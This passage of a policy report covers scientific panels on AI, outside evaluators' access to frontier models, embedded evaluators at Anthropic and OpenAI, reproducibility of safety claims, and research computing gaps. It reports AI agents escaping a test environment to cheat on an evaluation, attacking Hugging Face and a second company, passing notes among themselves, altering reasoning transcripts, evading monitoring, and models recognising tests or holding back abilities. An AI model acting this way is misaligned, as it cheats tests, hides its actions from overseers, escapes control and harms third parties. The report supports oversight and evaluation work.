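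Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who discuss the evidence repeatedly instead of voting on it. Where they can't agree, they say so, using standard terms for how likely something is. He recommends that NeurIPS start with small trials.

He admits that the conference depends heavily on industry money and that companies have obvious interests in AI policy, but he thinks NeurIPS could manage this as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. That is optimistic. A reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, but if much of the field works for AI companies or takes their money, excluding everyone with a conflict would leave out many of the people who know most. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with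 the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023.

Another difficulty is that NeurIPS has a narrower range of expertise than the IPCC, which has separate working groups for the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. Many people at NeurIPS could judge whether a safety test works, but far fewer could judge how a licensing system would affect small companies. NeurIPS would be better placed to answer technical questions for regulators, such as what a particular test can detect.

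Scientific consensus does not guarantee action either. Global emissions are still higher than when the IPCC began, even though its reports have informed every major climate treaty. But the IPCC did make it much harder for governments to claim that the basic science was in doubt.

### Three scientific panels

Three international bodies now do parts of this work.

| | Members | Mandate | Use so far |
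|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts for the 2026 edition, chaired by Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations | Summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and safeguards, without recommending policies | The California experts and legislators both used the first edition |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years | Publish a yearly assessment that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it | Too new to have a traceable effect on any law |
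| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts, independent of AI companies | Advise regulators on general-purpose models and alert them to serious risks | Its value depends on whether the European Commission acts on its alerts |

The International AI Safety Report has the best claim to have influenced policy. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary, while those that wait may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues quoted this passage and based their account of AI's risks on the report. The Assembly committee quoted the same passage on the first page of its analysis of SB 53. The report's influence on a state law is therefore unusually easy to trace, though it mainly contributed a way of framing the problem. It doesn't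 recommend policies, so it can't be the source of any particular duty in the law.

The second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. The United States had backed the first edition but did not back this one. That makes the report less useful for persuading the government with the most power over frontier AI companies, though it doesn't affect the quality of the evidence.

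The UN panel has the same problem. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, though the United States voted against the appointments. Before the members were chosen, Bommasani wrote that the panel's exact function was unclear and that American hostility might put it at risk. Its advantage over the International AI Safety Report is that nearly every country has a formal stake in it, including many with no AI industry and little say elsewhere.

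The EU panel has a narrower scope but more direct influence on regulators. Its members can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU, even if the model is below the size at which the strictest rules normally apply. The Commission can then investigate. Few scientific advisers anywhere can trigger a regulatory process this way. The Commission is reportedly planning to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, but these investigations follow the companies' own disclosures, so they are not evidence that the alerts work.

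#### Bengio at the Security Council

Bengio went further than any of these panels when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. He summarises evidence as chair of the International AI Safety Report, but in this speech he advocated policies. According to the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. He also called for licences, compulsory liability insurance, a shared definition of AI incidents and a common system for reporting them.

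The Council can pass resolutions that bind every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Two of those members are the United States and China, where most of the leading companies are based. Bengio said he was encouraged that the UN Secretary-General and many national leaders had called for control of frontier AI that week. They had done so before he spoke, and they and Bengio were all reacting to that summer's escapes of AI agents. If governments adopt something like his proposals, it will be hard to separate the speech's effect from that of the incidents.

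A scientist's roles as policy advocate and summariser of evidence may also conflict. Advocating a policy gets a scientist more attention than only summarising evidence, but opponents can then portray the summary as advocacy. Bengio has kept recommendations out of the report, which helps, though some readers will still not separate the report from his advocacy.

### What gets lost between research and policy

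Most policy advice on AI receives much less scientific attention than California's did. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks described in 18 reports by US state committees on AI with those in 65 research documents from a widely used database of AI risks.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
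| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| AI working worse for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |

The state committees were therefore more interested than researchers in explainability and unequal performance, and much less interested in catastrophes. This is partly sensible, because a state government that wants to use AI for benefits claims has to worry about fairness now and can do little about a model escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is also uneven, because the research documents set out to classify risks, while many of the committees had other tasks. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, before the worst incidents. California's entry is a 2023 report on generative AI, not the later one on frontier models.

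The committees heard from academics, but often heard more from companies. Of the 35 outsiders who contributed to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues also found that many recommendations were vague. Several committees mainly proposed more study or another committee.

Earlier research found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But states whose politicians already want to regulate AI are also more likely to set up a committee. That enthusiasm may explain both the committees and the laws, so the finding doesn't show that the committees' advice led to the laws.

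Researchers are partly responsible for the gap. Tran, Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research*, reviewed 65 papers on using AI to teach or assess social and emotional skills, such as managing one's feelings. Some of these systems try to read children's emotions from their faces, which raises questions for regulators. Yet 47 of the papers, or 72%, stated no policy implications. Of the 18 that did, half stated only one.

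This is one small field, and AI safety researchers may well do better. A paper on an early prototype may have no useful implications for policy, and forcing policy advice into it would be worse than giving none. But when a result does matter for policy, Tran and colleagues want researchers to specify who should act, what they should do, why, and in which circumstances. The biologists of 1974 did roughly this when they asked the NIH for guidelines.

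## How much of frontier AI can outsiders see and test?

Scientists who advise governments on frontier AI need evidence about particular models, and the companies that build them hold most of it. These companies decide which outsiders may test a model before release, what to tell them about it, and how long they get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it, and time to test it as three separate parts of external access.

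### What can an evaluator find out?

With black-box access, an external evaluator can only question a model and read its answers, sometimes with its visible reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all the internals and retrain the model.

Black-box testing is weakest at detecting things a model rarely does. Suppose a model correctly answers a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 200 times has an 18% chance of seeing a correct answer, and would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities might estimate the rate from a single query, at least if the answer is short. The rare answer matters because if a million users each asked once, about 1,000 of them would get it.

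A model may also have an ability that it doesn't show, because it refuses or because it recognises a test. An evaluator can ask the company for a version that doesn't refuse, but can't rule out through questions alone that the model is performing below its ability. With white-box access, the evaluator can briefly retrain the model on the task. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably already had the ability.

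Even a well-prepared evaluator can run out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, used Anthropic's API to test Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

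Outsiders can't find mistakes in a company's reasoning just by questioning its model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since.

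Time limits what evaluators can do with their access. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests, but hardly enough to follow up a strange result with a new one. Sonnet 4.5 needed follow-up tests because it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition, which outsiders cannot do with black-box access alone.

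Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model and to information about it into three levels:

| Level | Questions an evaluator can answer | Questions that remain | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Does the model give dangerous help when asked in these ways? Do its safeguards stop known attacks? | Did it fail a task because it can't do it, or because it held back? | A minor update or a low-risk model |
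| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | How likely is a rare dangerous answer? What did the company's own tests leave out? | Would a little retraining bring out an ability that the tests missed? | A large jump in capabilities |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | What could the model do if someone retrained it or removed its safeguards? Do its internals suggest that it recognises tests? | Do staff follow the company's safety procedures from day to day? | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

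### How much access is "appropriate"?

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission can now enforce. Charnock and colleagues say "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and they think these correspond to their three levels of access.

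This is their reading rather than the EU's. If they are right, the wording is so loose that a company could give an evaluator black-box access and hardly any information, call it best practice, and still keep its promise. The Commission could fix this by saying which kinds of model need which level, much as the last column of the table does.

Companies have real reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can retrain a model, or study the filters that block dangerous requests, may learn how to get round the safeguards, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone. Evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy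 weeks before a release.

Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries could deal with most of these problems. Auditors in those industries read sensitive documents in supervised rooms, using temporary accounts that show them only what they need. This argument is convincing for documents but less so for the weights of the newest models, where a single leak could help many attackers. Researchers are developing tools that let an evaluator analyse a model without seeing its weights, but these are still cumbersome for large models. A lack of staff time is the weakest excuse when it comes from the richest companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

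### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI then acknowledged that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports what emerged later. The agents had passed notes to one another for months and had broken into a second company. OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' activity.

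Hugging Face did not need permission to report an attack on its own computers. Most of the other public information came from OpenAI, which published a technical report in August. Without OpenAI's records, outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the months of note-passing. If the agents had escaped without attacking anyone, the public might never have heard about it.

METR learned more, with OpenAI's consent. Two researchers, from METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, as it stood on 21 July. They found several weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the test and letting METR publish the result. But it decided what the researchers would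 examine, and a test of the monitoring can't explain why the company ran its models without safeguards.

Even complete records might leave some questions open. Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that the agents had tried to hide what they did by altering the transcripts of their reasoning. Investigators therefore need records that the agents couldn't change, such as logs kept on a separate machine. Manning's colleague Alan Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to read the records "super, super unreliable".

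Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The most serious risks may come from models that a company is still using only internally, and those risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do such work itself, but the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion.

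### Evaluators who work inside the companies

The companies had already tried something similar on a small scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, between February and March 2026. In September, after the summer's escapes, Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would too.

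Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". The company gave the six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

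A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (the interpretability company). Between them they will examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad: risk assessments, with access like an employee's | Narrower: each assessor works within an agreed scope |
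| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Who can end it | Anthropic is under no legal duty to keep it going | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks; OpenAI is under no legal duty to renew them |

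Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he also says the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different commitment, the promise companies made in the White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

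A narrow scope can still produce useful answers. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its staff will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look for this in training, evaluations and internal use, and check whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. These are among the questions that outsiders could not answer about the Hugging Face attack. But an assessor who notices something worrying outside the agreed scope may not be free to investigate it.

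Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If its access is poor, readers will know not to take a report that found no problems as assurance that the model is safe. The disclosure does OpenAI little harm if the access is good.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. A bank can't remove its examiners, though, because the law gives them the right to be there. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would have a similar right, but METR doesn't. Embedded evaluators also depend on the staff's willingness to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made some employees more cautious.

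Payment is another difficulty. By Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its latest assessment at Anthropic. Accenture, a consultancy Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and in December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. It therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, though it may still do honest work. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

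### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims before its staff moved in. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July. The report raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

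*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that claim for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented it.

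They could not confirm that the models were well aligned. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This reassurance is limited, since a model that is safe because it isn't very capable may soon have a much more capable successor, for which Anthropic would need a different argument.

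METR staff, who had much deeper access, made the next assessment to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

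Anthropic's public August report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less sure, saying it "seems plausible" that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the indicators implied a figure of 1.97. The public wording may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to 2.

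The exact figure matters because companies set thresholds for taking further precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could publish these conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A year before, METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged the company's redactions justified on balance. For the 2026 assessment, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

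Anthropic said that it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, since describing how to automate AI research could intensify the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about them, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". One compromise would be to show the evidence to a second body that already handles companies' secrets, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and let that body say whether it agrees with METR.

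### The most important claims are the hardest to check

In most of science, researchers publish enough detail for others to repeat their work. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argued that in frontier AI, claims with higher stakes come with less of this detail. Someone who reports a score on a standard image-recognition test usually publishes the code and test images. A company that reports that its tests found no dangerous help with biological weapons from its model may publish only a paragraph of prose, even though governments and customers may rely on that claim.

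To check such a claim, an outsider would need to know how the testers worked, what they counted as dangerous help and why, and what the tests covered. Companies almost never publish the first two. A 2025 index gave leading developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a model may have scored well on some questions because it had seen the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues also discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. They regard this as the most cooperative disclosure they could find, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

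They want NeurIPS to set rules for any paper that claims a frontier model is safe enough, is below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. Researchers would list each such claim, what it covers and what someone would need to check it. They would then put it in one of three tiers:

1. **Public:** the researchers publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that anyone can rerun the test. This is the default.
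2. **Controlled:** publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the public gets a summary.
3. **Restricted:** not even a confidential panel can see the material. The researchers can mention the claim as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed would probably fall into the second tier if it were a safety claim in a NeurIPS paper. The third tier is the proposal's best feature, because a company could keep its evidence secret but would then have to claim less. At present, a company can withhold evidence and still make the strongest possible claim.

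But NeurIPS can enforce its rules only on people who want to publish there. Companies make their most consequential claims in reports on their own websites, and could leave them out of conference papers. The rule would therefore affect academics more than the companies that make release decisions, unless regulators adopted the same tiers. The pattern is also partly a matter of judgement, because Vishwarupe and colleagues rated how reproducible each type of claim is rather than trying to reproduce a sample of them.

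Repeating a test also helps only if the test measures the right thing. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass the second time too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. This is a reason to publish more of the evidence, so that outsiders can help improve the methods.

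### Researchers with no agreement at all

Most researchers will never work inside Anthropic. They use the same products as everyone else, under terms of service that usually forbid trying to bypass the safeguards or reverse-engineer the system. Looking for faults often involves doing these things, so researchers risk losing their accounts and perhaps being sued.

Outsiders who test a model can be banned from using it. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen showed in IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. They reported that Midjourney had banned Southen after his first results, and again when he opened a new account. Reporting a flaw to the company can go more smoothly. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers found that a simple request made ChatGPT print passages from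 its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical "safe harbour" to protect people who test AI systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Companies would promise not to sue them. Companies would also protect their accounts, for example by letting a university or another independent body approve researchers, or by giving banned researchers a fair appeal. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed a letter in support.

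A year later, Longpre and a larger group considered how people should report flaws they find in AI. Software companies have long had routine ways to receive reports of security holes. For AI, the group wanted a standard report form, programmes at each company that accept reports about more than security, and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. The central body matters because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others, and a researcher who has to contact ten companies separately may contact only one.

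One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. This objection has grown stronger as models have become better at cyberattacks, and it is a good reason to make people register before they test for the most dangerous abilities. It is much weaker for tests of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a hiring tool discriminates.

Adoption has been patchy:

- **American law:** since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue or close accounts. In October 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety testing from a ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because it thought the researchers' problems came from other causes, such as companies' terms of service.
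- **California:** the experts who advised the state recommended legal protection for independent researchers, but legislators left it out of SB 53.
- **The EU:** companies that sign the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after release, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A researcher whom no company has accepted gets no such promise.
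- **Companies:** several pay people who find ways round their safeguards, but often only for particular faults and under confidentiality agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such schemes for many companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that any company can adopt.

A voluntary statement is useful because a researcher can point to it if the company later objects. But it offers the least protection where researchers most need it, because the companies that adopt one are likely to be those that already welcome criticism.

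Researchers can avoid asking for permission by using open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without an account that a company could close. During the attack in July, Hugging Face's defenders turned to a Chinese open-weight model after the safeguards on American models interfered with their work, according to Fortune.

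## Do outsiders have the computing power, people and money?

Researchers who download an open-weight model still need chips to run it, colleagues who know how to study it, and money for both. Frontier AI companies have far more of all three than anyone else. But much safety research needs only a tiny fraction of those resources, so the size of the gap matters less than which projects outsiders can't do because of it.

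### The gap in computing power

Researchers train and run AI models on chips called GPUs. Newer chips are faster, so the research group Epoch AI converts each company's fleet into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier. Companies rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch bases its estimates on electricity use and spending, and the true figure could be from 1.25 to 2.19 million. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve customers.

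Universities have a few hundred advanced AI chips at best. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100s, and the University of Texas at Austin announced that it would buy 600, which put them among the best-equipped universities in the world. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, academics with access to GPUs typically had between one and eight.

Governments have set up shared resources to narrow the gap. The US launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally supported machines, which have a total of 1,360 H100-class chips and a larger number of older ones. Britain's Isambard-AI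 supercomputer has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Germany's JUPITER, the most powerful public machine in the EU, has about 24,000, which AI researchers share with climate scientists and many others.

| Who | Chips of roughly H100 class |
|---|---|
| An academic with access to GPUs, 2024 | 1 to 8, often older |
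| Princeton's purchase, 2024 | 300 |
| NAIRR's federally supported machines, January 2026 | 1,360 |
| Isambard-AI, April 2026 | 5,448 |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | About 1,740,000 |

Public funding for AI computing is growing. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is spending $100 million on a programme that will start with ten regional AI computing hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). But OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, or $100 million every 18 hours. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, which would still give it less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2025.

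NAIRR also depends partly on the companies. The cloud provider Voltage Park promised it a million H100-hours, equivalent to 114 chips running for a year. But by January 2026, the contributions from Nvidia, Amazon and Google's cloud services were "on pause". Representatives of every provider sit on the committee that matches projects to machines. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. A researcher planning to expose a flaw in a company's model might well do this.

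### How long would it take to repeat a company's experiment?

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) is a good test of whether outsiders have the computing power, because it is a large study but far from the largest. It aimed to predict how much a model improves with more training by trial and error. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and its biggest single run took 100,000.

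A British researcher could apply to the funding agency UKRI for computing time through its Gateway route. Each successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to use within three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The experiment would take 40 awards, or ten years, including two and a half years for the biggest run, even if the researcher won the full amount every time, started each award as soon as the last one ended, had chips as fast as the original team's, and never had a failed run.

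For comparison, Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 GPU can do at most about 989 trillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about 350 million GPU-hours.

| Computing power | The 400,000-hour experiment | Training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
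| One Gateway award after another | 10 years | Nearly 9,000 years |
| Eight chips running nonstop | Nearly 6 years | About 5,000 years |
| All of Isambard-AI | 3 days | Over 7 years |
| All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 14 minutes | Just over 8 days |

No university could repeat the training of a frontier model, and Britain could do it only by closing its national AI supercomputer to everyone else for years. The British programme has another route that offers up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough to do the smaller experiment three times. But Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* restricts this route to projects that fit the government's "AI for Science" priorities, which include nuclear fusion, medical research and AI-driven discovery, but not AI safety. The US Department of Energy Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* lets a project ask for up to two million node-hours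 on the Frontier supercomputer, where each node has four AI chips.

So governments already own enough chips for experiments of this size, and could help safety researchers a lot by changing who qualifies to use them. NAIRR suits these researchers better, since its first listed focus area includes making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy. But applicants may wait three months for a decision and up to three more weeks for access, by which time a company may have replaced the model they wanted to study.

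### What can researchers do with a few chips?

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, estimates that people who run or lightly retrain an existing model typically need four to eight H100s. It predicts that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. A Gateway award would be enough to run eight chips continuously for 52 days.

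That is enough for much of the safety and interpretability work on open-weight models, such as checking whether visible reasoning mentions a planted pattern, because most of these experiments require running a model many times but not building one. Incident analysis, reviews of safety cases and studies of how people use explanations need hardly any computing power.

Training models from scratch costs more. When Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered biological hazards out of the training data, they used models with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token:

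6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

At the speed assumed for Grok 4, that is about 16,000 GPU-hours, so a Gateway award would cover less than two-thirds of one model. Comparing four filters with an unfiltered model would take five models, or 80,000 GPU-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian language model, gives a price of €2 per GPU-hour on slightly older chips. At that price, the comparison would cost €160,000, which a well-funded laboratory can afford but a doctoral student usually can't.

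Computing power isn't always the main obstacle. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, surveyed more than 400 US AI researchers and found that more of them named talent than computing power as important to a project's success. The survey covered AI research in general and predates the enormous recent growth in the companies' computing power. Still, a group that is granted a million GPU-hours can't do much with them if it has lost the person who knew how to run large experiments.

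### Who is leaving the universities?

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas have watched colleagues at both institutions leave for AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) call the result a "Silicon Tower", in which a small group of people holds more and more of the expertise. They warn that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

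They also say that work inside the companies has changed, with staff using models months ahead of the public's. By OpenAI's own figures, its median researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. What a day of an agent's work is worth is hard to know. Academics use agents too, but they use older models and have to pay for them, so they may fall further behind even if nobody else leaves.

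Chandar and Frazier's concern about expertise applies even to outsiders who don't need the newest model, such as a lawyer drafting a liability rule. This is because a regulator or court needs people who understand the technology and don't work for the company whose conduct it is judging.

AI researchers began moving from universities to industry long before the current boom. In 2011, new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and universities in almost equal numbers. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to universities, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*. Professors who leave also stop training students, so universities can lose more than one researcher with each departure.

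Pay is an obvious reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The NSF's main fellowship for doctoral students pays $37,000 a year. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old who had left his doctoral programme about $250 million over four years. Few people get offers that large, but universities can't match ordinary industry offers either.

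Computing power also draws people away from universities. Zellers, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Washington, explains in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that large-scale basic research was hard to do at a university and getting harder. Public computing programmes might therefore help universities keep some staff, as well as helping those who remain.

Few people anywhere work specifically on AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from about 400 in total in 2022. OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees at the time. The safety estimates include teams at the companies, but probably miss many academics working on similar problems under another name. Companies don't publish comparable counts of their safety staff,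 so the split between insiders and outsiders is uncertain.

### Who pays for safety research?

Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero is unusually large. Most grants for safety research outside the companies come from much smaller programmes.

| Programme | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million over several years | British government |
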